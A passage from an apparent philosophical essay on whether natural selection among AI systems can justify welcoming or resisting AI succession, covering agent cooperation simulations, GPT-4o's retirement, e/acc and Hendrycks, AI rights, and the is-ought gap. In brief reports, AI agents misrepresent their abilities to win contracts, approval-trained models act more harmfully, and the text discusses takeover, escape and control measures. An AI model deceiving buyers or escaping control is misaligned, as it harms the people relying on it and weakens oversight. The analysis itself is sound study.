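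Other experiments test whether aggressive strategies win. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if they betray each other than if they cooperate. He gave each model three styles of prompt, making 12 combinations. More successful strategies were more likely to be copied, until one type took over. When the types started out equally common, cooperation was the most frequent winner in 10 of the 12 combinations.

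In a harsher version, two thirds of agents started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves went wrong at random. Aggression took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs, depending on the combination. By chance alone it would have taken over in about 67 per cent of runs. It beat that rate in only three combinations, so most of its success came from starting in the majority.

Large groups are less encouraging. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who told their AI assistants to act either selfishly or for the collective good. Users tended to copy the model and instructions of others who were doing better. The assistants played three games, in groups of 4 or 64. Welfare in the table runs from 0 for the worst possible total payoff to 100 for the best:

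| Game | Collective instructions, groups of 4 | Collective instructions, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 40% | 11% | 65 | 4 |
| Averting a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57 | 23 |
| Sharing a resource that regrows | 56% | 19% | 91 | 15 |

In the public-good game, cooperation spreads more easily in small groups. Each unit an agent contributes becomes two, which the whole group shares equally. In a group of 4, the agent gets back half a unit, so it loses the other half. In a group of 64, it gets back only 0.03 units and loses almost the whole unit. Small groups are also more likely to contain only cooperators, and such groups do well enough for others to copy them.

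Users put the selfishness into these assistants, so the simulation is about which instructions people will copy, not what AI systems want. It also leaves out reputation, communication and punishment, the main ways human groups enforce cooperation. Willis and colleagues recommend such mechanisms for that reason. If an agent lost access to a computing service for taking more than its share, users would have less reason to copy its instructions.

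Telling AI agents to cooperate can also leave them worse off. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), cooperative groups based on smaller models sometimes harvested so little from a shared resource that they starved, while groups told to be selfish often survived longer.

### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The company also made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it was too formal. In February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

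The warmth that users missed kept GPT-4o in service for about six more months, and some of that warmth passed to a successor. This resembles Hendrycks's prediction that people will hesitate to delete a charming system. OpenAI could still retire the model because it alone held the weights. If the weights had been open, any user willing to pay for a computer could have kept the model running.

Calling GPT-4o selfish adds little to this account. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, angry customers got the old one back within three months, and their demand is enough to explain its return. If GPT-4o had valued its own survival, we would expect other signs besides popularity. For example, it might have urged users to campaign whenever it learned that OpenAI planned to retire it.

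The replicator sense of "selfish" may be more useful. Boudry and Friederich think it helps to look at culture from the point of view of the thing being copied when people copy without much reflection, as with superstitions, addictions and catchy tunes, but helps less when people choose deliberately. GPT-4o probably had users of both kinds. Someone who preferred its writing style got what she wanted, and her preference is enough to explain why that trait spread. But if someone felt unable to stop talking to it and was later glad it was gone, the trait that kept him there spread to his detriment. Asking former users a few months later whether they still wanted the model back would help distinguish these cases.

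### Does competition make AI less safe?

Hendrycks argues that competition has been eroding the safety of AI for decades. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess, and it followed explicit rules that its programmers could inspect. Twenty years later, AlphaZero learned chess, Go and other games by playing against itself, but its reasoning was much harder to follow. Language models then developed abilities that their makers had not expected. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb.

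This history shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that competition between companies was the cause, since a monopolist would also have wanted the method that worked better. Deep Blue was safe because a system that can only play chess has few ways to hurt anyone, not because its makers had resisted commercial pressure.

Boudry and Friederich offer aviation and nuclear power as counterexamples. Airlines compete partly on safety and investigate accidents thoroughly. An airline that neglects security can lose its customers. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards.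 Some analysts think nuclear regulation has become excessive.

These industries became safer for somewhat different reasons. Airline passengers risk their own lives in a crash, so they have a strong reason to care about safety. Electricity customers may live hundreds of miles from the reactor, so much of the pressure for safety has to come from regulators. Neither case suggests that competition alone would have been enough, and Boudry and Friederich don't claim that it would.

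Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI can fail in more ways than nuclear power. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on known failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas AI could help someone make a biological weapon, concentrate political power or escape control, and other dangers may not have occurred to anyone yet. They reply that a wide range of uses will bring a wide range of tests. This is a reasonable answer to the prediction of instinctive selfishness, but a weaker answer to worries about accidents. Their comparison with breeders who knew no genetics has the same weakness, because a breeder can discard a plant after a bad harvest, while some AI failures might be impossible to reverse.

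Recent evidence suggests that AI companies select for good behaviour, at least where they can measure it. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools, and that newer models score better on alignment tests. The low cheating rates of leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic fit this view. But as Eicher's simulation showed, better scores are reassuring only insofar as the tests reflect what models do in use.

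Buyers are a less reliable influence. Many GPT-4o users wanted a warmer model, which may or may not have been better for them. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents bid for contracts and could rewrite their own instructions. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result. In another experiment, by El and Zou (2025), models trained to win an audience's approval also behaved more harmfully. In both experiments, the people or systems choosing rewarded what they could see.

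Sometimes the people harmed are not customers. Willis and colleagues mention that automated programs collecting training data for AI companies have overwhelmed small code-hosting websites with traffic. A company that slowed its collection would spare the websites but get its data later than its rivals, and its customers would probably never know. A rule that made companies pay for the disruption could solve this problem, but better-informed buyers would not.

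## Whether the outcome of selection should be welcomed or resisted

A rule that made AI companies pay for swamping small websites would rest on the value premise that companies should not harm outsiders to get ahead of their rivals. Few people would dispute that premise, but people disagree much more about whether AI systems should one day take over from humanity. Some well-known figures in AI would welcome this, while others want governments to prevent it. Both sides appeal to evolution, but neither conclusion follows without a claim about what is good.

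### Spencer's precedent

Herbert Spencer drew political conclusions from the struggle for survival before Darwin published his theory. In *Social Statics* (1851), he described the misery of people who could not support themselves as part of a severe but kindly discipline that improved humanity. He opposed state relief for the poor because it interfered with that discipline. His reasoning was roughly this:

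1. Competition weeds out the people least able to support themselves.
2. This improves humanity in the long run.
3. The improvement matters more than the suffering it requires.
4. So the state should not interfere by helping the poor.

Line 3 is openly a value premise, but the word "improves" may contain another. If "improves" means only that later generations will be better at surviving, line 2 may be true, but it gives no reason to want the result. If it means that they will be happier or kinder, the struggle for survival does not guarantee that.

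In his later ethics, Spencer judged conduct by whether it brought more pleasure than pain, so he had a standard that did not come from evolution. To justify refusing relief to the poor by that standard, he needed to show that it would make people happier overall. Some arguments for welcoming AI successors have a similar structure, with humanity in the place of the poor.

### Complexity, design and digital minds

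The neural network pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber expects AI to spread through the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. He reasons in Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017) that space is hostile to people but suits robots, and that it holds far more resources than Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. Many AI systems with conflicting goals would compete and collaborate there. People might upload their minds to join in, but they would have to change beyond recognition to keep up.

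Schmidhuber thinks it is OK that humans will play no significant part in this, because he sees our civilisation as one step on the universe's path towards higher complexity. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he says we should be "delighted" to take part. His argument seems to be:

1. AI systems will make the universe far more complex than people could.
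2. A more complex universe is better, even if people have little to do with it.
3. So people should be glad that AI systems will take over.

Line 2 does not depend on what selection favours, so Schmidhuber is not calling the winners good because they win. But it is doubtful that complexity is worth so much. A war between two robot fleets might be more complex than a peaceful village without being better. Line 1 is uncertain too, since selection sometimes favours simplicity. The parasites that spread in Tierra had little more than half as many instructions as their ancestor.

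Even someone who accepts both premises could object if the AI systems harmed people. Parents may be delighted that their children will surpass them and still not want to be killed by them. Schmidhuber expects most AI systems to find space more interesting than life on Earth, so in the future he expects, they might leave people alone. Welcoming AI systems that destroyed humanity would require a stronger premise, that the added complexity is worth more than the lives lost.

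Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, separates his forecast more clearly from his reasons for welcoming it. In an interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he gives four reasons why power will pass to AI or to people enhanced by it: humanity has no single government or shared view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He adds that the result could be good or bad.

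Sutton has different reasons for viewing it positively. Understanding intelligence would be a great success in a project people have pursued for thousands of years. It would also begin an "age of design", in which the designers of an AI system would understand how its intelligence works and could change it deliberately, whereas people can have children without such understanding. Sutton ranks this transition with the formation of stars, planets and life, and thinks people should be proud of it. He also considers the present state of the world "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change.

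None of these reasons depends on the claim that whatever wins a competition is good. Sutton values AI partly because he expects design to replace replication. But his reasoning applies best to AI that its designers understand, and today's developers often don't understand the AI they build. Anthropic, for example, could not find a single root cause of its models' biased reasoning.

Sutton's shorter statements are easier to attack. In *The future of AI*, the summary of a talk, Sutton writes that one can view AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". Taken alone, this goes straight from what will happen to how people should respond, so it needs the reasons he gives in the interview.

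Sutton also says that people can choose whether to regard AI systems as their offspring and celebrate their achievements. Patel objects that kinship is not enough. The Nazis were human, but nobody should be comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Similarly, a Russian who disliked the tsar had good reason to ask what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it. Patel would try to give AI systems good values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, without planning their whole future, much as parents do with children.

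Sutton replies that people disagree about values and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants. But a company that builds humanity's successors also imposes a future on everyone else. Sutton accepts that change should be voluntary, which counts against succession through competition. If a country declined to hand decisions to AI and lost its power to countries that handed them over, its citizens would not have chosen that change.

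Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, seems to hold a more confident view, though the evidence is second-hand. The physicist Max Tegmark described a debate between Page and Elon Musk, and Hendrycks quotes Tegmark's summary of Page's position. According to Tegmark, Page sees digital life as a "natural and desirable" stage in the development of the cosmos, and thinks the result is "almost certain to be good" as long as people leave digital minds free. Tegmark also recalled that Page called Musk a "speciesist", meaning someone who thinks a mind is inferior because it runs on silicon.

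That accusation contains the best argument for Page's position. If a digital mind could enjoy its life as much as a person can, it is hard to see why what it is made of should matter. But equal concern for digital minds is no reason to let them displace people, just as equal concern for foreigners is no reason to welcome an invasion. The claim that freedom for digital minds will almost certainly turn out well is a forecast, and it seems too confident now that AI agents have broken into real companies' systems.

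### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants AI and other technologies to advance as fast as possible. One of its founding texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, starts from physics. It describes a tendency of matter to arrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy, or disorder. On this account, life copies itself because more copies use more energy. Intelligence helps living things find resources, and capitalism directs resources to the companies and states that use them best. The movement therefore aims to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations, with "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". In outline:

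1. The universe favours civilisations that capture and use more energy.
2. People should promote whatever the universe favours.
3. So people should speed up the growth of such civilisations, whether or not they are human.

The physics in line 1 is about which futures are more probable. Calling this a "will" makes line 2 sound more reasonable than it is. A reader's comment on the *Notes* imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the ecosystem. The doctor could explain the nitrogen cycle perfectly without giving her family any reason to let her die. A defender of e/acc could answer that civilisation matters more than the nitrogen cycle. That is surely right, but it is a value judgement, and the defender would then be relying on it instead of line 2.

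The *Notes* also contain arguments that do not depend on the will of the universe. One is that regulators cannot steer a complex economy because their information is incomplete and their models are crude, whereas competition among varied companies reveals what is useful. This is a serious argument against some kinds of regulation. The *Notes* support it with Fisher's theorem, which does not guarantee that variety will raise fitness, and fitness is not the same as usefulness. In the simulated market that charged agents for every token, for example, selection favoured agents that gave useless answers.

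The *Notes* also argue that most free energy lies beyond the solar system, so life and intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to spread. Anyone who wants more conscious minds in the universe therefore has a reason to build them from other materials. This holds only if the winners of the competition would be conscious. The *Notes* dismiss the worry that "zombie" intelligences might take over because they would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, but offer no evidence for this. Hendrycks's idea of fitness convergence suggests instead that competition could eliminate systems that spend effort on pleasure or friendship. If consciousness used resources without helping a system compete, selection would tend to remove it, even though some accelerationists want to spread it.

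The *Notes* add that humans would never have emerged if every ancestral species had been afraid of evolutionary forks. We may be glad to exist, but it doesn't follow that our ancestors should have welcomed their replacement. A fork also doesn't have to destroy the older line, since wolves still live alongside dogs.

To find out whether someone values selection itself or something it might produce, we can ask which winners they would regret:

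| Who welcomes the outcome | What they value | Winners they should regret |
|---|---|---|
| Spencer | More pleasure than pain | Survivors who are less happy |
| Schmidhuber | Complexity | Simple replicators that crowd out everything else |
| Sutton | Understanding, design and voluntary change | AI systems that nobody understands and that seize power |
| Page, as Tegmark reports him | Free digital minds | Digital minds that enslave one another |
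| e/acc, without the "will of the universe" | Growing, conscious civilisation | Unconscious systems that spread efficiently |

Someone who thinks that whatever wins is good has no separate reason for valuing the outcome, so the is-ought objection applies directly to them. People who welcome the outcome for some other reason have to defend what they value and show that competition among AI systems is likely to produce it.

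### Huxley and Dawkins on resisting nature

Darwin's ally T. H. Huxley, in *Evolution and Ethics* (1894), accepted that moral feelings had evolved but pointed out that immoral ones had too, so the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. Huxley blamed some of the confusion on the word "fittest", which suggests "best". Like Moore after him, he imagined a colder world, where the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae.

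Huxley thought that society progressed by replacing the struggle for existence with an "ethical process", which aims at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". He argued that people should combat the struggle instead of imitating it. This advice depends on a value premise and is not derived from biology. Huxley assumed that anyone with the power to make things better has a paramount duty to use it, and remarked that nobody professed to doubt this.

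Huxley exaggerated the conflict between virtue and survival. He wrote that goodness is opposed "in all respects" to what brings success in the struggle, yet Muir's gentler hens outlived the aggressive ones. The Spectator complained in 1893 that evolution was as much at work in producing moral obligations as in shaping the falcon's beak, and that when Huxley wrote "combating" he really meant "modifying". The philosopher John Dewey, in an 1898 essay also called *Evolution and Ethics*, found expressions in Huxley's lecture that softened the opposition. These corrections are fair, but they do not make evolution a moral guide, because if it produced both kindness and cruelty, people still need some other reason to prefer kindness.

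George Williams, the critic of group selection, later went further than Huxley and argued that natural selection is immoral, not merely amoral. Selection has no intentions to blame, so his claim makes most sense as a judgement on the suffering that selection involves.

Dawkins ended the first edition of *The Selfish Gene* (1976) by saying that humans alone can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators. Contraception, an everyday example he gave later, shows that people can act in ways that limit the spread of their genes, but not that they always should, since caring for one's children also helps one's genes to spread. People likewise have no reason to oppose every trait that selection favours in AI, which may include writing good code or diagnosing illness accurately. To decide which traits to resist, people have to say what they want from AI.

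### Hendrycks's case for intervening

Hendrycks accuses people who welcome an AI takeover of confusing evolution with progress. The charge fits the e/acc appeal to the will of the universe better than Schmidhuber, whom he quotes. Under the heading "Evolution Is Not for the Good of the Species", he lists harms that evolution has done to humans, such as an appetite for sugar and fat, which leads to obesity where food is plentiful, and a bias towards kin, which feeds racism. He thinks evolution would be bad for AI systems too. Living things have developed claws, shells and toxins in arms races that cause suffering and often leave nobody better off. Groups of altruists are also unstable, because selfish individuals can exploit them. AI systems might therefore end up in perpetual conflict.

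These examples refute the idea that evolution reliably makes things better, provided that obesity, racism and suffering are bad. With its value premise stated, the case for intervening looks like this:

1. Without intervention, selection will probably produce AI systems that do great harm to people.
2. People can prevent much of this harm at a reasonable cost.
3. People ought to prevent great harm to one another when they can do so at a reasonable cost.
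4. So people ought to intervene.

The conclusion now follows without an illicit step from "is" to "ought". Critics can still dispute the facts, and Boudry and Friederich doubt line 1, while accelerationists doubt line 2. Schmidhuber's argument also becomes valid once he states that complexity is good, so validity alone doesn't show which argument to accept. But more people accept line 3 than would accept human extinction for the sake of complexity, and someone who values complexity can accept line 3 too.

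The exact wording of the value premise matters, because a premise that people should only maximise total wellbeing might imply that humanity should be replaced with happier machines. Hendrycks recognises this danger. Anyone who opposes replacement in every case needs to add that existing people have a claim not to lose their lives or their future, or that the survival of humanity matters in itself.

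Hendrycks suggests that when moral theories conflict, AI systems could simulate a "moral parliament", in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability of being true. In his example, utilitarians hold 40 per cent of the seats, and Kantians and virtue ethicists 30 per cent each. The utilitarians might want to replace humans, and the Kantians might forbid it without caring how well people live. They could agree to keep humans and make them as happy as possible. But the bargain depends on how many seats each theory gets, so somebody has to decide how probable each theory is.

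He also has an argument for people whose main aim is to fill the universe with intelligence. If they slowed AI down, they would lose at most a few galaxies per year of delay, whereas in a disaster they could lose everything. Suppose they could eventually settle a billion galaxies and would lose five for each year of delay. A ten-year delay would lose them 50 galaxies, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of losing everything by more than one in 20 million.

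This argument starts from its opponents' values but supports a different policy. It assumes that delay reduces the risk, which might be false if careful developers stopped and reckless ones carried on. It also leaves out people alive today, some of whom might die of diseases that faster progress would have cured. Someone who cares mainly about them would need a different calculation.

### Withholding rights from AI

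Hendrycks recommends that governments give AI systems no rights "for the next several decades", and that developers avoid building systems that can suffer or deserve rights. He thinks people and AI might one day share a society fairly, but that if people granted rights too early, they could lose their ability to influence which systems spread. An AI system with a right not to be deactivated could keep running even if it proved dangerous, and systems might imitate human traits to win such rights.

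The two parts of the proposal work well together if developers succeed in building only systems without interests, because withholding rights would then wrong nobody. If they fail, withholding rights could permit harm on an enormous scale, since a company can run millions of copies of one model. The proposal therefore needs a way to tell whether a system can suffer, and a value premise about what to do while nobody knows. Fixing the period at several decades also leaves little room to respond to new evidence.

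Sutton takes the opposing side. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical, and warned against confining them to an inferior status. But power alone does not give a system interests. A chess program can beat every grandmaster without having any interest in whether it keeps running. Slavery also usually means forcing someone to work against their will. If developers bred a system that wanted to help people, they would not be forcing it, though some people would still think it wrong to create a willing servant.

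Whether to welcome or resist the outcome depends partly on whether selection gives AI systems selfish motives or only selfish effects. If only their effects are selfish, switching them off need not frustrate any wish to survive. If they want to survive, they are more dangerous, which strengthens the case for controlling them, but people also have more reason to ask whether controlling or deleting them wrongs them. Facts about selection don't settle whether wanting something is enough to give a system interests, or whether it must also have feelings.

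Hendrycks's reasoning applies to some rights more than others. A right to stay switched on would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous system, and a right to own property could give it power. A rule against causing an AI system pointless suffering would do neither. Many countries let farmers cull animals but forbid cruelty to them. Governments could similarly forbid cruelty to AI systems while letting people shut them down. Developers could also store a retired model's weights instead of deleting them.

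### Controlling how AI reproduces

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want centralised human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". They argue that people and AI systems need some of the same resources, so a system that copied itself efficiently would sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival. This could happen without hostility. The abstract of their paper, which The Living Library reproduces, also proposes treating model variants as genetic material and changing selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage.

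Acting early makes practical sense, because AI systems that had begun to spread by themselves might be very difficult to remove. Smallpox, Quillette's example, is the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated, and that took centuries of effort. But the demand for complete control needs a stronger justification.

Müller and colleagues cite the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. The principle is that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Their own rule goes further because it requires people to prepare for the worst outcome experts foresee, whether or not the measures are cost-effective.

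That rule also doesn't clearly favour one policy, because the worst outcome of central control is terrible too. Hendrycks warns that a repressive regime with advanced AI could watch the public and make its own values almost impossible to replace. Sutton opposes centralised control based on fear and prefers decentralised cooperation, while *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* points to the danger of corruption at the top of a hierarchy. Advocates of central control therefore have to show that escaped AI is a greater threat than the people in charge would be, or propose ways to limit those people's power, such as having several governments inspect one another's data centres.

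Incomplete control could still be worth having. In the earlier example of 1,000 developers, the chance that at least one would let a self-copying AI system escape within a year was about 63 per cent. If inspections cut each developer's yearly risk from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, that chance would fall to about 10 per cent. Over ten years it would still reach about 63 per cent, so the inspections would delay the risk without removing it. Whether the delay is enough depends on what people do with the extra time and on what the inspections cost.

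Regulators would also have to define reproduction. A cloud company may start and stop thousands of copies of a model as demand changes, and requiring a permit for each copy would be expensive and do little good. A rule against systems that copy themselves without permission would be narrower. Rana and Singh propose adding a test of evolvability to existing checks for capability, bias and deception.

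Hendrycks proposes other ways to weaken selection for selfish AI. He urges companies and countries to cooperate so closely that they "extinguish competitive pressures". He also wants regulators to approve AI systems as aviation authorities approve aircraft, but to decide what to forbid before accidents happen. Another proposal is an "AI Leviathan", a group of cooperating AI systems that would, with human help, stop any single system from seizing power. He admits that the Leviathan would be useless against a system stronger than all the others combined, and that its members might collude against people. It is also hard to reconcile with complete human control, because people would have to trust some AI systems with power over others.

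If AI systems have interests, these may include an interest in reproducing. People neuter cats without much guilt, but regard the forced sterilisation of humans as a grave wrong. Whether preventing an AI system from copying itself is closer to the first case or the second would depend on what the system wanted and what it would lose. Even an AI system with the moral status of a person could hardly have a right to unlimited copying. If each copy had a vote, a single system could outvote a city by copying itself a million times before an election. A society that included AI citizens would therefore need limits on copying, but it would also have to ask whether humans alone should set them.

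## Whether any fact about selection can support a norm

The case for limiting how AI reproduces and the case for welcoming AI successors both need a value premise. If facts about selection could supply that premise, one side might be able to prove its case from biology alone. Philosophers have proposed several ways of deriving an "ought" from an "is", and some work in a limited sense.

### What logic alone can yield

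Hume's thesis has a modest version and more ambitious ones. In *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* (1989), the philosopher Charles Pigden separates three claims that people often run together:

- Logical autonomy: no moral conclusion follows by logic alone from non-moral premises.
- Semantic autonomy: no moral word means the same as any non-moral expression.
- Ontological autonomy: moral truths concern special properties that are not part of the natural world.

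Pigden thinks Hume was making only the logical claim. Hume's reason was that the conclusion of a valid argument cannot contain anything that is not already in the premises. "Competition will replace people with AI systems" contains no "ought", so "People ought to make way for AI systems" cannot follow from it.

In 1949 the logician Arthur Prior defended the principle that an "ought" can't be derived from facts alone, but in 1960 he attacked it. One of his counterexamples apparently derives an "ought" from the premise that the English drink a lot of tea. If that premise is true, then it is also true that either the English drink a lot of tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because an "either ... or" statement is true whenever at least one of its parts is true.

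The obvious reply, that this mixed sentence isn't a moral claim, faces a difficulty that Beall (2011) sets out in *A neglected reply to Prior's dilemma*. If the sentence is moral, Prior has derived a moral claim from a fact. If it is factual, we can combine it with another factual statement, "The English do not drink a lot of tea", and conclude that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is a moral claim. Either way, a moral conclusion seems to follow from factual premises.

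Pigden replies that "The English drink a lot of tea" also implies "Either the English drink a lot of tea or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs," but nobody thinks we can learn about hedgehogs by studying tea. He proves that if a term appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises, we can replace it throughout the conclusion with any other term of the same grammatical type, and the argument will still be valid.

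The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that replacing "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs" made a valid argument invalid. Then the premises could be true and the hedgehog conclusion false. Now let "ought to be shot" mean "are hedgehogs". The premises don't contain the phrase, so they remain true, but the original conclusion is now false. No reinterpretation of the non-logical words in a logically valid argument can make its premises true and its conclusion false, so the original argument was not valid.

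This also deals with the other half of Prior's dilemma. When the mixed sentence is a premise, the premises already contain "ought". Someone who thought the English rarely drank tea would have little reason to accept the mixed sentence unless they already believed that New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Logic can therefore yield an "ought", but not one that guides anybody. From "AI systems will outcompete people" we may infer both "Either AI systems will outcompete people or people ought to welcome them" and "Either AI systems will outcompete people or people ought to destroy them".

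Pigden's proof treats "ought" as an ordinary term rather than a logical word like "not". Some logicians disagree and have built special logics of obligation. *Hume on Is and Ought* relies on a longer proof by Gerhard Schurz for these logics. Unless the logic itself contains a principle linking facts to obligations, any argument from facts to a duty to smite the godless would work just as well for a duty to smite the godly. Maitzen disputes both men's views and has looked for a non-trivial derivation with true premises.

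Logic alone cannot derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, but it also cannot derive a substantive conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them. The is-ought gap therefore does not show that moral claims merely express feelings or that there are no moral facts. It also leaves open whether definitions or discoveries could connect facts to values.

### Promises and duels

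John Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, tried to make the connection through the meaning of "promise":

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. So Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. So Jones ought to pay.

Searle adds premises to close the gaps. One is that Jones is speaking seriously and not, for example, acting in a play. Another is that promising is by definition undertaking an obligation. A third is that other things are equal, meaning that nothing cancels or outweighs the obligation. Searle maintains that none of these premises is moral. Unlike Prior's "ought", the one in line 5 is not idle, since it requires Jones to pay Smith rather than do something else.

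Critics suspected that "other things are equal" contains a hidden moral judgement. Jones might need the money to save a relative's life, and somebody has to decide whether that matters more than the promise. Searle replied that the qualification could go into the conclusion, which would become "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay". Pigden agrees that this would still be a moral conclusion.

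R. M. Hare's objection is more damaging. We can infer from the meaning of "promise" what Jones ought to do by the rules of promising, but people can understand those rules and reject them. Pigden compares them to the rules of duelling. In 1829 the Earl of Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of deceiving the country, and Wellington challenged him. By the code of honour, Winchilsea had to apologise or fight. Many people who understood the code thought duelling was barbaric and that nobody had a moral duty to take part.

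The philosopher William Godwin took a similar view of promises. He argued that if an act is right, you should do it whether or not you promised to, and if it is wrong, having promised doesn't justify it. This view is eccentric, but Godwin understood what "promise" means. So to get from line 1 to a moral duty, Searle needs the premise that people ought to follow the rules of promising.

Searle's reply to cases like the duel was that obligations require consent, and Winchilsea had not consented. Pigden points to Orestes, who in Greek legend had two duties he had never agreed to. He had to avenge his father but also spare his mother, who had killed his father.

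Commercial competition also has rules of a kind. A manager may say that the company ought to release its model before a rival does, meaning that it will otherwise lose customers. People can understand this "ought", like the one in the code of honour, without accepting it as a guide. Searle's argument gives it no extra force, because that argument derives an obligation from a promise, and being subject to selection involves no promise.

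### Could goodness turn out to be fitness?

Moore's open-question argument against defining "good" in natural terms is that we can always sensibly ask whether things that fit the definition are good. This shows at most that "good" doesn't mean the same as the proposed definition. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and chemists discovered that it was. The terms "water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning but refer to the same stuff. Pigden argues that Moore was wrong to infer from the indefinability of the word "good" that goodness was a special, non-natural property.

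If goodness were identical with some natural property, facts could settle moral questions. *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism, Autonomy* explains that, on this view, a natural fact makes each moral truth true and could not obtain without that truth. Likewise, a glass cannot contain H₂O without containing water. But nobody could have worked that out by logic alone before chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Hume's logical point could therefore be right even if moral facts are natural facts.

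Even then, fitness is a poor candidate for what goodness is. Chemists accepted that water was H₂O partly because its composition explained how water behaved, and because the liquid in rivers and rain turned out to be H₂O. They would have rejected the idea if rivers had contained no H₂O. Someone who identifies goodness with fitness has to show that fitness similarly matches what people confidently call good, and it matches badly. Smallpox spread very well for centuries, and agents in the simulated market that charged them for every token spread by giving useless answers, but people wouldn't call either of these good.

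Fitness also changes with the environment in ways that goodness does not seem to. In Spiegelman's experiments, RNA that resisted a certain chemical was fitter than the ordinary type only when that chemical was present. It would be odd to say that adding the chemical made the resistant molecules morally better.

Other natural properties, such as happiness, health or the satisfaction of desires, match our judgements about what is good much better than fitness does. A naturalist therefore has no reason to identify goodness with fitness, although a defender of that view could insist that smallpox was good. Anyone who chose happiness instead would still have to find out whether competition among AI systems was likely to produce it.

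### Evolved morality

In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), the philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson try another way of bringing ethics into biology. They deny that there is an absolute barrier between "is" and "ought". They argue that natural selection has given people "epigenetic rules", inherited biases in how the mind develops, and that some of these produce our feelings of right and wrong.

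Ruse and Wilson's main example is incest between brothers and sisters, which produces more children with serious genetic disorders. Children who live closely together during roughly their first six years seldom feel sexual attraction to each other later, so most people have avoided incest without relying on any knowledge of genetics. This was true even of unrelated children raised together in Israeli kibbutzim, who seldom became attracted to each other. Ruse and Wilson think that cultures then turned the aversion into a taboo.

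They give a similar account of duty in general. In their view, no morality binds everyone regardless of what they want, but selection favoured belief in one because people who hold that belief cooperate better. An intelligent species with a different evolutionary history might sincerely regard cannibalism as a duty.

An evolved aversion to sex between people raised together may explain why people condemn incest. If two unrelated adults who grew up on the same kibbutz fall in love, that aversion can make their friends uneasy, even though its biological reason, avoiding inbreeding, does not apply. Biology can explain why the friends feel uneasy anyway, but knowing where the unease came from does not settle whether it is any reason to think the couple are doing something wrong.

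Ruse later said more plainly that he was not trying to justify morality. Ruse (2009), in *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*, argues that Spencer's kind of evolutionary ethics failed because it relied on the doubtful claim that evolution is progressive. In his view, ethics is an adaptation like hands or teeth, with no deeper foundation, and looking for a further justification is a mistake. He is therefore explaining moral belief without deriving what people ought to do.

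Ruse discusses four projects that the philosopher Philip Kitcher distinguished in 2003. Kitcher rejected deriving new basic moral principles from evolution and was undecided about whether evolution could tell us what kind of thing morality is. He accepted using evolution to trace the history of morality. He also accepted arguments that combine facts about evolution with a value premise, namely a moral principle that people already hold. One such argument is that our kinship with other animals gives us duties towards them.

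If Ruse and Wilson are right, AI systems with their own evolutionary history could acquire norms that people found repugnant. No standard independent of both would oblige either group to accept the other's norms.

### Natural goodness and selected functions

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), the philosopher Philippa Foot started from the way we evaluate plants and animals. An oak with shallow roots is defective, and so is a wolf that eats the kill but takes no part in the hunt. Foot argued that human virtues have a similar basis because people need justice and trustworthiness to live well as human beings, so someone who lacks them has a defect like the wolf's.

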